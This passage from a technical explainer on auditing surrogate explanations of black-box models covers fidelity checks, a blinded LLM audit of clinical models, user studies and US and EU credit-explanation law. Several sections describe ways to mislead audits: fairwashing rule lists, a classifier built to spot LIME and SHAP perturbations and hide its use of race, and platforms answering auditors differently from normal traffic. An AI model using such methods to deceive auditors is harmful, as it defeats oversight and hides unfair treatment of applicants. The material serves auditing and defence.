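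| Distance from the explained point | Share of test points | Average squared difference | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.3 | 4.3% | 0.109 | 0.26 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 17.4% | 0.084 | 0.58 |
| 0.7 or more | 78.3% | 0.044 | 0.79 |
| All | 100% | 0.054 | 0.74 |

The overall error is the average of the regional errors, weighted by the share of test points in each region: 0.043 × 0.109 + 0.174 × 0.084 + 0.783 × 0.044 ≈ 0.054. The surrogates were worst close to the points they were meant to explain, but only 4.3% of test points fell there, so the overall error hardly reflects it. Burger chose places on the boundary, where a network's output tends to change fastest, so the contrast may be smaller elsewhere.

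A surrogate's measured error also depends on the width of the neighbourhood. In *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, Shrestha, Dubey and Liu tested LIME, a popular method that explains one prediction by fitting a linear surrogate to altered copies of the case. On a wine classifier, LIME's typical error (RMSE) was 0.009 for a neighbourhood of width 0.1 and 0.848 for one of width 4. A provider could quote either figure for the same method and black box.

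Some test inputs can't occur in reality. When Burger added random noise to five columns of census data, about 73% of the resulting records broke a physical constraint, mostly by having a negative capital gain or capital loss. The data record both as amounts of zero or more. Noise has an even chance of making each zero negative, so a person with zero for both has a 75% chance of getting at least one negative value. Agreement between the surrogate and the original model on such records is poor evidence that they agree on real applicants. Resampling real records from the same neighbourhood produced no violations.

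### The same outputs from different features

Even on realistic inputs, a surrogate can match the outputs while relying on different features. Burger refitted local surrogates after shuffling each column of their training inputs separately, which breaks the correlations between features. The average squared difference from the black box rose only from 0.0064 to 0.0066, but the feature with the largest weight changed in 20% of cases, compared with 8% from drawing a new sample alone.

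Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, prove that even a surrogate with perfect fidelity can leave out the features the black box uses. This can happen when other features together reveal the missing one, as postcode and income might reveal race. Their second theorem gives a limit on how much fidelity the omission costs. Let

- a be the share of cases on which the best readable surrogate disagrees with the black box
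- r be the share on which the best model without race, readable or not, disagrees with it
- g be the extra disagreement from leaving race out of a readable explanation of that race-free model

Then some readable surrogate that doesn't use race disagrees with the black box on at most a + 2r + g of the cases. If a is 3%, r is 4% and g is 1%, the limit is 12%, so a surrogate that never mentions race could agree with the black box at least 88% of the time, even if the black box uses race directly.

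An auditor who wants to know whether a black box uses race can fit one surrogate with race as a feature and another without it. If the two match the black box about equally well, their fidelity on those inputs doesn't show whether it uses race. The auditor then has to change race while holding the other features fixed, or compare the black box's outputs for real applicants who differ in race but in little else.

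### Surrogates built to mislead

A company can exploit this freedom on purpose. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, wrote a program that searches for rule lists that imitate an unfair black box but look fair. It minimises

(1 − β) × disagreement + β × unfairness + λ × number of rules

where unfairness is the difference between two groups' rates of favourable predictions, and β sets how much a fair appearance counts. For a model predicting income, the chosen rule list agreed with the black box on 90.8% of people and cut the apparent unfairness from 0.13 to 0.058. For a model predicting reoffending, it cut unfairness from 0.17 to 0.080 but agreed on only 74.8%, low enough that an auditor should object.

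A surrogate can make an unfair black box look fair, and testing it on new people doesn't reliably expose this. In *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (2021), Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues built surrogates that showed less than half the black box's unfairness on four datasets. The surrogates still agreed with the black boxes on more than 81% of cases in the reoffending data and more than 90% in the other three datasets. The trade-off between agreement and unfairness was similar for people whose data hadn't been used to build the surrogates. Aïvodji and colleagues recommend calculating the range of unfairness among all surrogates that reach a given level of agreement. If that range runs from fair to unfair, one fair-looking surrogate is no evidence that the black box is fair.

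Signed errors within groups are more revealing, because a surrogate can hide part of the gap in approval rates only if its average error differs between the two groups. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) cautions that fidelity also differs between groups when a surrogate is merely imperfect, and that no method eliminates fairwashing in general. But an auditor who can query the black box can count its approval rates directly, without a surrogate.

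Surrogates can mislead experts too. Lakkaraju and Bastani built a bail model that used race and gender, then generated an explanation that omitted both and included prior jail terms. Experts in law and criminal justice were 9.8 times as likely to trust the model after seeing this explanation as after seeing the model's actual rules.

In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) changed the black box instead of the surrogate. LIME and the related method SHAP alter a case's features and record how the output changes. The altered cases often look unlike real ones, so a classifier can learn to recognise them. Slack and colleagues built a model that decided by race alone when a case looked real and by an irrelevant feature when it looked altered.

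On data about criminal defendants, LIME ranked an irrelevant feature first for every test case when applied to a racist model built to fool it. The attack worked less often on SHAP, removing race from first place in 84% of cases with one irrelevant feature and 67% with two. On real cases, the model built to fool LIME always gave the same decision as the openly racist original, and the one built to fool SHAP did so 91% of the time.

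The attack depends on telling real cases from altered ones, so an auditor should use real records or plausible alterations of them. A provider might still recognise the audit. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) describes how platforms can answer an auditor's queries differently from ordinary traffic, and how auditors can defend against this by checking the answers against their prior knowledge or an independent source. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) notes that fairness figures depend on the sample, so an auditor should not let the provider choose it. Where the law gives access to past decisions, the auditor can resubmit those cases and see whether the answers match the original decisions.

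### A blinded audit with planted flaws

Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, tested whether an auditor with nothing but queries can describe a model and find its faults. From a large stroke trial they took 25 facts recorded about each patient at entry, and trained four kinds of model to predict death, and death or dependency, within six months. This gave eight clean models. They then made three flawed copies of each, for 32 models in all:

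- One copy lowered the log-odds by 1.0 for a subgroup, such as women with a particular loss of vision. A patient with a true predicted risk of 50% would come out at 27%.
- Another reversed a known risk factor, so that being drowsy on arrival, for example, lowered the predicted risk.
- The last added a sudden jump of 1.0 in the log-odds, up or down, above some age, blood pressure or delay.

OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra audited each model three times. It could run calculations and request predictions from the audited model, but it couldn't see that model's internals and wasn't told whether the model had a planted flaw. It had to return a surrogate, a list of problems and a list of unexpected relationships. Liu and Yang set the judging rules before the first run, and a program applied them.

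The log-odds from GPT-6 Astra's surrogates differed from the audited models' by 0.126 on average, compared with 0.186 for a surrogate fitted by a standard analyst's method. Near a risk of 50%, these errors are about three and five percentage points. GPT-6 Astra's surrogates had a median of 128 terms, against 42 for the analyst's, so part of their advantage came from extra length that made them harder to read. Both kinds of surrogate did worst on neural networks, with errors of 0.269 and 0.302 respectively.

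A surrogate can have a low average error and still miss the flaw. If the flaw shifts the log-odds by 1.0 for 6% of patients, a surrogate that misses it but is otherwise perfect has an average error of only 0.06. The separate list of problems is therefore essential.

GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. All three failures were on one model, a logistic regression in which visuospatial disorder (trouble judging where things are) lowered the predicted risk of death instead of raising it. That reversal was the smallest of those planted. Because the three runs on each model always agreed, the result amounts to 23 successes on 24 models, with a 95% interval of 80% to 99%.

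The auditor also raised many false or trivial alarms. Liu and Yang could check 1,089 of its reported problems against the models:

| Result of the check | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | 434 | 40% |
| Present, but smaller than the threshold of 0.25 log-odds | 412 | 38% |
| True of some patients, but not on average | 79 | 7% |
| Not found in the model | 164 | 15% |

Most of the small effects were steps in tree-based models, whose predictions naturally move in steps. The planted flaw came first in the list in 68 of the 69 successful runs, but the first item can still be wrong. On clean models, 21 of 24 runs listed at least one problem, and in 11 of them the first problem listed was not in the model.

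Liu and Yang wrote an auditing script that found all 24 flaws. It had the advantage of built-in information about the three kinds of flaw and the list of established risk factors. GPT-6 Astra did not have the list, but its instructions named the same three kinds of flaw. The test therefore shows that queries can reveal large flaws of a known kind, but it does not show how well either auditor would find an unexpected one.

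Describing a model faithfully also didn't lead to reliable medical discoveries. Of the 601 unexpected relationships that GPT-6 Astra drew from the clean models, only 11% held in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% of random pairs of features. After a check on the training data, the rate rose to 33%, about the same as the 30% for a conventional regression scan.

### What access to the internals adds

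Liu and Yang also gave GPT-6 Astra the weights of the two clean neural networks. Its surrogates hardly improved, with a mean R² of 0.951 compared with 0.947 from queries alone. Access to the internals matters more for claims about how the model reaches its outputs.

A builder can test whether a surrogate is faithful by fitting it to features of the network's representation z, such as those from a sparse autoencoder, and then removing a feature from z. If feature j has score c_j and weight w_j in a linear surrogate, the surrogate predicts that removing the feature will lower the output by w_jc_j. The builder subtracts c_jv_j from z, where v_j is the feature's direction, runs the rest of the network on the result, and compares the actual change in output with the predicted one. Subtracting from z, instead of replacing z with the autoencoder's reconstruction, leaves everything else in z unchanged.

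For example, suppose two features are always active together with a score of 1, and the network uses only the first, with a weight of 2. A surrogate that gives each a weight of 1 matches every output, but removal exposes the difference:

| Removed from the network | Actual fall in output | Fall the surrogate predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Feature 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 2 | 2 |

Testing only the joint removal of the pair would have hidden the error. Single removals can also mislead if the network holds the same information twice, as when two rubric questions always get the same answer, so the builder should try both single and joint removals.

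Many language models rescale their representation before computing the output, which complicates testing a feature by removing it. Suppose a network divides (3, 4) by its length, 5, and outputs the first entry, 0.6. Removing the second entry by setting it to zero leaves (3, 0), whose length is 3, so the output rises to 1 even though the second entry affects the output only through the length. Chlenski and colleagues derived a formula that separates this indirect effect from the direct one, and found the indirect effect small in the pair of models they examined. Removing a feature can also leave a representation that no real input would produce, so it helps to compare the result with that of removing unrelated features of similar size.

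Inspecting a model's internals gives weaker evidence of faithfulness than changing something and measuring the effect. Chlenski and colleagues compared attention, the weights that determine how much a language model draws on each part of a text. Attention patterns agreed closely between open models, with a median squared correlation of 0.90, but one model's attention explained less than 1% of the variation in how another model's answers changed when sentences were deleted.

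### A checklist

These checks are listed roughly in order of effort, starting with the easiest. A surrogate that fails an early check needs repair before the later ones are worth running.

1. Write down which cases the surrogate has to describe. Draw test cases from them that played no part in fitting it, and don't let the provider choose the sample.
2. Resubmit some past cases to the black box and confirm that it gives the decisions on record, allowing for any update to the model since.
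3. Report the average squared difference and the share of equal decisions, each beside the figure for a constant guess.
4. Repeat both measures for each outcome, near the cut-off and within each subgroup. Keep the signs of the errors, and set the lowest acceptable agreement before seeing the results.
5. Count the black box's favourable decisions in each group directly.
6. Refit the surrogate on resampled data, and again without each sensitive feature. If fidelity barely changes, the surrogate's weights and omissions are not evidence of what the black box uses.
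7. Change one feature at a time, keeping each case plausible, and compare the direction and size of the two models' responses.
8. Plant a flaw that would matter in practice in a copy of the black box, refit the surrogate, and see whether someone who doesn't know about the flaw can find it. Check every reported problem on the model itself.
9. If the internals are available, remove the surrogate's most important features from the original, singly and together, and compare the changes with those the surrogate predicts.

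## Testing whether people decide better with it

A predictor can pass every technical check and still not help the person who uses it. Most tests of corrections simulate the user, but a real person may overlook a wrong score, change a correct one, or ignore the scores. In 2025, Sinha and Zhang still called the effectiveness of human interventions an open question.

### Four groups and some wrong predictions

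A good user study randomly assigns people to four groups and gives each group the same kind of cases. The first group gets no help, the second sees only the model's prediction, the third also sees the concepts, and the fourth can also change the concepts and watch the prediction update. Comparing the decisions of the first and second groups measures the value of having any model. Comparing the second and third measures the value of readable concepts, and comparing the third and fourth measures the value of intervention. Without the prediction-only group, researchers may credit the concepts with a benefit that came from the prediction.

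Some predictions also have to be wrong, or people could score perfectly by copying the model. If m is the share of predictions that are right, then

overall accuracy = m × (accuracy when the model is right) + (1 − m) × (accuracy when it is wrong)

Suppose the model's accuracy m is 0.8, and the concepts raise people's accuracy by 10 points when the model is wrong but lower it by 3 when the model is right. Overall accuracy then changes by 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 3 = −0.4 points. People catch more of the model's errors but do slightly worse overall, so a study should report the change in accuracy separately for cases where the model is right and cases where it is wrong.

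### Fraudulent emails and sparrows

Bogani, Debole and colleagues ran this design twice in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026), with 705 participants and 6,959 judgements in total. In the first study, 363 people decided whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent. The task was familiar, but concepts such as "time pressure" were open to interpretation. In the second, 342 people classified sparrows as one of two species, an unfamiliar task with more visible concepts, such as "striped chest". Each model used six concepts. Each person judged ten cases without feedback, and the model was right on eight of them.

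| Support | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Prediction alone | 81% | 79% |
| Prediction and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Prediction and changeable concepts | 83% | 83% |
| Copying every prediction | 80% | 80% |

The next table gives the p-values, which the researchers adjusted for the number of comparisons. Values below 0.05 count as significant.

| Comparison | Emails | Sparrows |
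|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone against no help | 0.043 | 0.51 |
| Concepts against no help | < 0.001 | 0.016 |
| Changeable concepts against no help | 0.002 | 0.005 |
| Concepts against prediction alone | 1 | 1 |
| Changeable concepts against prediction alone | 1 | 0.64 |

In both studies, people did better with readable support than with no help, but not significantly better than with the prediction alone. In the sparrow study, only the groups that saw concepts did significantly better than the group with no help. However, the scores were 82% with concepts and 79% with the prediction alone, a difference that could easily be chance. A rough calculation from the published odds ratio gives a 95% interval for this difference from a loss of about two points to a gain of about nine.

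On the emails the model got wrong, people who saw only the prediction were 55% accurate, and people who also saw the concepts were 68% accurate, a significant difference (p = 0.047). However, the people who saw the concepts did not do significantly better on these emails than people with no help. The concepts may only have stopped the wrong predictions from misleading people.

The sparrow concepts gave no such protection. Calculated from the rounded figures, people's accuracy when the model was wrong was about 69% with no help, 55% with the prediction alone and 50% with concepts. The difference between no help and concepts was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.058). When the model was right, concepts raised accuracy to 90%, from 74% with no help.

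Two of the sparrow concepts were misnamed. The "crested head" detector learned from labels for "brown crown", which describes colour, and the "warm-coloured eyebrow" detector learned from labels for the nape, the back of the neck. Anyone who corrected these concepts by looking at the bird was correcting a different property from the one the detector had learned, so better names might have produced a larger benefit.

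Uneven dropout also affects the sparrow study. Of the 196 people who failed an attention check, 130 were in the group with no help. Those who remained in that group may have been unusually attentive, which would make the support look less useful than it was.

### The third who never changed a concept

About a third of the people who could change concepts never did (31 of 87 for emails and 30 of 86 for sparrows). When Bogani and colleagues left these people out of the sparrow results, accuracy with changeable concepts rose to 86%, significantly above the 79% for the prediction alone (p = 0.049).

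The people who remained had chosen to interact and may already have been more careful, while the prediction-only group still included its less careful members. Bogani and colleagues reply that the same exclusion made no comparable difference for emails. But the difference between the two studies is smaller than they imply, since in their tables the exclusion raised the odds of a correct answer, relative to no help, by about 24% for emails and 36% for sparrows.

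A fairer estimate includes the people who could change the concepts but never did. For sparrows, people who could change the concepts scored 83%, and people who could only see them scored 82%. If the option made no difference to those who never used it, the one-point gap came entirely from the 65% who did, which implies that it raised their scores by about 1.5 points.

Most of the rise from 83% to 86% came from cases where the model was right, although Bogani and colleagues attribute it mainly to better resistance to the model's errors. Accuracy rose from 89% to 91% when the model was right and from 60% to 65% when it was wrong. Right predictions were four times as common, so they contributed 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 points to the rise, while errors contributed 0.2 × 5 = 1 point. The advantage over the prediction alone was also significant only when the model was right.

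People changed wrongly detected concepts more often than correctly detected ones. With sparrows, they changed 33% of the wrong detections and 5% of the correct ones. With emails, where it is harder to say whether a concept is present, they changed 22% and 9%.

### Trust and confidence

Being able to change concepts made people more confident about sparrows than having no help (a median rating of 4 out of 6, against 3), but made no difference for emails. Overall trust did not differ significantly among the three groups with a model. However, people who had changed a concept agreed less strongly than the prediction-only group that the system could outperform a novice. Their lower trust on this point was a small mistake, because the model outperformed unaided participants in both studies.

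Wrong concepts may also lead people to reject correct predictions. In an exploratory analysis of the sparrow data, each wrong concept multiplied the odds of following a correct prediction by 0.72 when people could only look, and by 1.21 when they could make changes. The difference between the two effects was significant (p = 0.042), but neither effect was significant on its own.

### Earlier evidence on corrections by people

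*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) reports two smaller studies that tested real corrections. In one, 104 lay people, in eight groups of 13, played blackjack while a model suggested moves. With the more accurate model, people chose the best move 91% of the time if they saw concepts, such as the total of their hand, and 85% if they didn't. With a less accurate model, the figures were 81% and 78%. The combined effect had a p-value of 0.042 in a one-sided test, which looked only for improvement. The usual two-sided test would give about 0.08.

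Letting players change the concepts did not significantly improve accuracy, and only 23 of the 52 players who had the option used it. Those 23 agreed with the model more often, but they did not play better with the accurate model. Furby and colleagues see this as a sign of possible over-trust.

In the other study, 12 doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology tried to tell melanoma from a harmless growth in ten photographs. The model was right on seven. Doctors who changed concepts were 79% accurate, and those who didn't were 78%. On photographs where they changed nothing, doctors agreed with the model 82% of the time, more often than it was right. Where they did change something, they had agreed with its first answer only 66% of the time. Furby and colleagues conclude that intervening helps people calibrate their trust. But doctors may have changed concepts because they already disagreed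 with the model. The study also had no comparison group that worked without help or saw only the prediction, so it can't show whether the concepts were useful.

In most groups, people's changes made the concept scores more accurate but not the model's predictions. Only 14 of the doctors' 93 changes altered the prediction. The benefits had been much larger in simulations, partly because simulated corrections can cover every concept, while these doctors changed two or three of 22.

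### How many concepts people can handle

*Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) asked 125 crowd workers to mark which of 8, 16 or 32 concepts were present in an image and then identify which of four classes a model would predict. A separate group saw example images instead of concepts.

| | 8 concepts | 16 concepts | 32 concepts | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
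| Concepts recognised, of those present | 71.7% | 61.0% | 56.8% | – |
| Median time per image | 17.4 s | 27.5 s | 46.2 s | 11.6 s |
| Model's prediction identified | 64.8% | 63.2% | 63.6% | 60.0% |

When people were given more concepts, they took longer to check them and missed more of them, but were no better at identifying the model's prediction. At the same rate, checking the 112 bird attributes in a standard concept model would take more than two minutes per photograph.

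When choosing between simpler and more accurate explanations, 82% of participants preferred 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and only 6% preferred 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a limit of 32, based mostly on these preferences. But participants' recognition of concepts fell by more than ten points when the number rose from 8 to 16, so a builder who expects people to check every concept should aim well below 32.

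Wermelinger, Lionetti and colleagues (2026) found in *Multi-Dataset Diagnostic Utility of Clinical Visual Concepts in AI Systems for Dermatology* that relatively few concepts were enough to sort skin conditions into nine broad groups. But the concepts had to be varied, because using only colours or only shapes lowered accuracy.

### Seeing the weights can distract from the case

Even a model with two features can make errors harder to notice. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices using a linear model's predictions. In the basic design, the model used two or eight features, and people either saw its weights or didn't. Everyone saw the same apartments and, in nearly every case, the same predictions.

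The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it priced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms $700,000 above an otherwise identical one with a single bathroom. People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were the best at guessing its predictions. But in the first two experiments, people who saw the weights corrected the inflated price less than people who saw only the prediction. On ordinary apartments, people did not follow the predictions more closely when the model was simple and its weights were visible, although on average they would have done better by copying the predictions.

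Two changes seemed to remove the disadvantage. In the third experiment, people estimated every price before seeing the model, and seeing its weights no longer made them worse at correcting the unusual prices. In the fourth, a message warned some people that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Among those warned, people who saw the weights did not differ significantly from people who didn't. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the numbers had distracted people from the apartment itself.

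The researchers had used those same weights to find the model's weakness and design the test around it. Readable weights may therefore be more useful to a developer or auditor with time to study them than to someone making one decision after another.

### Trials with doctors

Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, tested a system that lists the signs behind its diagnosis and marks them on the image. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which reuses the data, reports that 116 clinicians judged the same lesions first without the system, then with its prediction, and then with its explanation as well. The explanations raised clinicians' confidence and trust compared with the prediction alone, but neither increase is a benefit when the diagnosis is wrong.

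In a second trial, reported in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), 76 dermatologists each diagnosed 16 images, first with a model's prediction and then with an explanation as well. Adding the explanation raised balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on melanomas and on harmless moles, from 79.9% to 82.7% (p = 0.013). That is less than half an additional correct diagnosis per dermatologist. Accuracy improved for 34 dermatologists, fell for 20 and stayed the same for 22.

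The dermatologists saw the explanations only on images they had already judged, so some or all of the gain might come from a second look. A control group that judged the images twice with the prediction alone would separate the two effects.

*A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026) surveyed 33 physicians and found that 88% thought it important for AI to explain a diagnosis. Yet half of the participants trusted false diagnoses across the types of explanation tested. Asking doctors whether they want explanations therefore can't replace testing them on wrong diagnoses, though these results don't show that the explanations caused the misplaced trust.

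### Designing the tool and its test

Six to eight concepts is a sensible starting point if people have to check them all. A model that needs more can show the ones that contribute most to the current decision, along with the combined contribution of the rest, so that people don't mistake the short list for the whole explanation.

People should be able to check each concept by looking at the case. A builder can test this before training by having two people label the same sample. Two of the researchers labelled Bogani and colleagues' test cases and agreed on 90% of the sparrow concepts but only 74% of the email concepts. If people often disagree about a concept, it should be defined more clearly or dropped.

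Since many people never use the controls, the tool should prompt them. It could have users enter their own judgement before they see the prediction, flag unusual cases, and have users confirm one or two concepts that could change the result. The apartment experiments support the first two ideas. These studies didn't test the third, so it needs its own comparison group.

The test also needs enough wrong predictions. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 55% to 68% in people's accuracy when the model is wrong, a study needs about 216 judgements of wrong predictions in each group. If each person sees two errors, each group needs somewhat more than 108 people, because answers from the same person tend to be alike. Bogani and colleagues had about 90 per group. Adding people is safer than showing each person more errors, because participants may learn to distrust a model that fails more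 often in the test than in normal use.

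## Deciding whether to rely on it in credit, medicine and AI oversight

Anyone responsible for a high-stakes decision must choose between a black box explained by a surrogate and a readable model used to make the decision directly. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues for the readable model. A surrogate that matched the black box on every input could replace it, so a surrogate that only accompanies a black box must differ from it on some inputs, and its explanations are wrong there. If the two agree on 90% of people, the other 10% get a wrong explanation.

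Whoever runs both models can easily catch those wrong explanations by comparing the models' answers for each person. It is more dangerous when the models give the same answers for different reasons. For example, the news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS, the proprietary score for the risk of reoffending. The linear model depended on race, and ProPublica accused COMPAS of depending on it too. Rudin replies that COMPAS might not use race. Race is correlated with age and criminal history, so a linear model that uses race could match the scores without showing how COMPAS works.

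Rudin also gives practical reasons. COMPAS uses more than 130 facts about each defendant. If staff mistype 1% of them, about 73% of questionnaires will contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.99¹³⁰), compared with about 3% for a model that uses three facts. On data from Broward County, Florida, the algorithm CORELS found a rule that uses only age, sex and prior offences. The rule predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. Rudin reports that it is as accurate as COMPAS. A judge can also see at once that the rule leaves out the seriousness of the current charge, whereas many judges may not know that COMPAS leaves it out too.

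### Why an accurate readable model often exists

The case for replacement needs readable models that are accurate enough. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, study when such models exist. They define the Rashomon set as all the models in a class F whose training loss L is within a margin θ of the best model's:

R = {f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f̂) + θ}

Here f̂ is the model with the lowest loss. If its error is 27% and θ is one percentage point, the set contains every model with an error of at most 28%.

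A simplified version of the argument takes two steps. Suppose that moving from one model to another changes the loss by at most K times the distance between them, and that some readable model s is within distance δ of f̂. Then

L(s) ≤ L(f̂) + Kδ

so s belongs to the Rashomon set whenever Kδ is no more than θ. A large set makes this more likely, because a readable model can be close to any of its members. If the set has room for four separate balls of models, and each ball contains a readable one, there are at least four to choose from.

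Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, explains why noisy outcomes tend to enlarge the set of models that perform about equally well. Two borrowers with identical records may have different luck, and no model can tell them apart. Extra complexity then mostly fits chance and worsens performance on new cases. The builder therefore has to use a simpler class of models, and a larger share of that class belongs to the set.

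The weak point is the assumption that some readable model is close to a good one, which the mathematics does not guarantee for a particular dataset. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) offers an easy test, which is to train several very different kinds of model. If they perform similarly, the Rashomon set is probably large, and a search for a readable model is more likely to succeed.

In Liu and Yang's stroke study, interpretable models predicted death or dependency within six months about as well as black boxes. On later patients, the AUROC was 0.794 for both logistic regression and an additive model with pairwise terms, 0.792 for boosted trees and 0.791 for a neural network. Interpretable models can also match black boxes on credit data. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) reports that a single small decision tree did so on FICO's data, with an accuracy of 72.3%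 and an AUROC of 0.790. A lender with data like these would need some reason other than accuracy to prefer a black box.

*Can we Agree?* (2023) notes that good models may rely on different features. Two lenders could therefore use equally accurate readable models and refuse the same applicant for different reasons. Even if each lender stated its own model's reasons correctly, neither could claim to have found the cause of default.

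### Images, trade secrets and opaque encoders

Rudin's argument is harder to apply to raw images and text. In the 2025 paper, Rudin calls many of these tasks non-noisy, since a picture of a chair always contains a chair, and accepts that very complex networks dominate them. The Rashomon effect may be weaker on such tasks. However, *Interpretable Machine Learning* reports that some vision networks constrained to be interpretable have matched unconstrained ones. Medical imaging often combines raw inputs with noisy outcomes, such as whether a woman will develop cancer within five years, so neither property is enough to predict how well an interpretable model will do. In predicting five-year cancer risk, AsymMirai was clearly less accurate than the black box it simplified.

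Companies may also not want to publish a readable model. According to Rudin, the documentation for COMPAS suggests that people could read the model if its owner disclosed it. Rudin thinks only policy can fix this and suggests two options. A law could ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate readable model exists, or it could require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate readable methods are on the same task. The ban would need an agreed margin for "equally accurate", in effect a legal value for θ, and an independent party to run the comparison. The reporting requirement would not need that margin, and it would still show when a black box was no more accurate than the readable methods.

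Only the head of a concept model, which turns concept scores into a prediction, is readable. The model deserves as much trust as a readable replacement only if users can check the concepts against the case, or if the builder has tested the concept scores for leakage and for reliance on the wrong part of the input.

### The reasons a US lender has to give

The difference between a replacement and a surrogate matters in practice under US credit law. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, part of the regulation under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, generally requires a lender to tell a consumer about a refusal within 30 days of receiving a complete application. The notice must either state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant of the right to request them within 60 days. Writing that the applicant "failed to achieve a qualifying score" is not enough.

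The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the reasons to describe accurately the factors the lender actually considered or scored. The lender may not leave out a principal reason, even if the applicant would not understand how it relates to creditworthiness. The commentary sets no fixed number of reasons but advises that more than four are unlikely to help.

In *Circular 2022-03* (2022), the CFPB told lenders that they could not excuse a missing or vague reason by saying their model was too opaque to understand. It added in an endnote that explanations produced after the fact only approximate a model, so lenders must be able to validate the accuracy of those explanations. In *Circular 2023-03*, the CFPB told lenders not to pick reasons from its sample checklist unless those were their actual reasons.

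The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025 (*Withdrawn Guidance*). The regulation and its commentary remain, including the accuracy requirement, so the withdrawal did not make invented reasons lawful. It did remove the bureau's explicit statement of how the requirement applies to complex models. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) explains how consumers' lawyers can still use withdrawn guidance in court.

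Suppose a lender uses this invented scorecard, with a pass mark of 30:

score = 50 − 0.4(card balances as a percentage of limits) − 15(late payment in the past year) + 1(years of credit history) − 3(credit applications in the past six months)

An applicant uses 70% of their card limits, paid late once, has a four-year history and made two recent applications. Their score is 50 − 28 − 15 + 4 − 6 = 5, so the lender refuses. Under the commentary, the lender can choose the reasons for refusal by finding the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below either the average for people who only just passed or the average for all applicants.

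| Factor | Applicant's points | Average, just passed | Shortfall | Average, all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card balances | −28 | −18 | 10 | −12 | 16 |
| Late payment | −15 | −3 | 12 | −1.5 | 13.5 |
| Length of history | 4 | 8 | 4 | 19 | 15 |
| Recent applications | −6 | −6 | 0 | −3 | 3 |
| Total, with the starting 50 | 5 | 31 | 26 | 52.5 | 47.5 |

When the applicant is compared with people who just passed, the main reasons are the late payment and the card balances. When the applicant is compared with everyone, they are the card balances and the length of history. A lender that gave only two reasons could name a different pair under each method. Naming all three is safer, and the notice can list "recent late payment, card balances relative to limits, length of credit history".

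Picking the most negative terms in the sum would give the wrong reasons for a refusal. It would list recent applications third, although the applicant made no more of them than people who passed. It would leave out the short history, because four years still add points. Butler and colleagues write that regulators in finance and healthcare already accept the coefficients of a linear model as sufficient explanation. To explain a refusal, though, the lender also needs a comparison group.

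Suppose the scorecard is only a surrogate for a black box that does not use late payments. People who pay late also tend to have high card balances, so the surrogate may match the black box's decisions well while giving weight to both. The notice would then name a factor that played no part in the refusal, which the commentary does not allow. The surrogate might also approve someone whom the black box refuses, and so provide no reasons for the refusal. A lender that keeps the black box should at least confirm each stated reason by changing that factor in the applicant's record and querying the black box again. Henckaerts and colleagues avoid the problem in insurance by designing their price table to be used in production in place of the black box.

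If a language model reads a credit file for a scorecard and wrongly reports a late payment, the notice to the applicant describes the scored factor accurately but gets the applicant's history wrong. A Colorado law that takes effect on 1 January 2027 addresses such errors. According to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026), banks will have to disclose when they use AI in decisions that affect customers, show customers all the data that AI used to refuse them, and let them correct mistakes. Readable features make it easier for customers to use this right, because they can dispute "late payment in March" but not the 200th entry of a representation.

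### What EU law asks for

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, and many people read it as giving a right to an explanation. Rudin objects that the regulation does not require a readable model and leaves unclear whether the explanation must be accurate, complete or faithful.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, which include most systems for scoring people's creditworthiness. Article 13 requires these systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret their output and use it appropriately. Article 14 requires them to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes understanding their limits, guarding against over-reliance and overriding their output. Article 86 gives people harmed by certain decisions a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's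 role and the main elements of the decision.

None of the three articles prescribes a type of model or a fidelity score, so a well-tested surrogate could be one tool for interpreting the output under Articles 13 and 14. It is a riskier basis for an explanation under Article 86, because a surrogate that relies on different features than the black-box model would misstate the main elements of the decision. The high-risk duties were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring. A builder should check the dates in the current text.

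### Medicine

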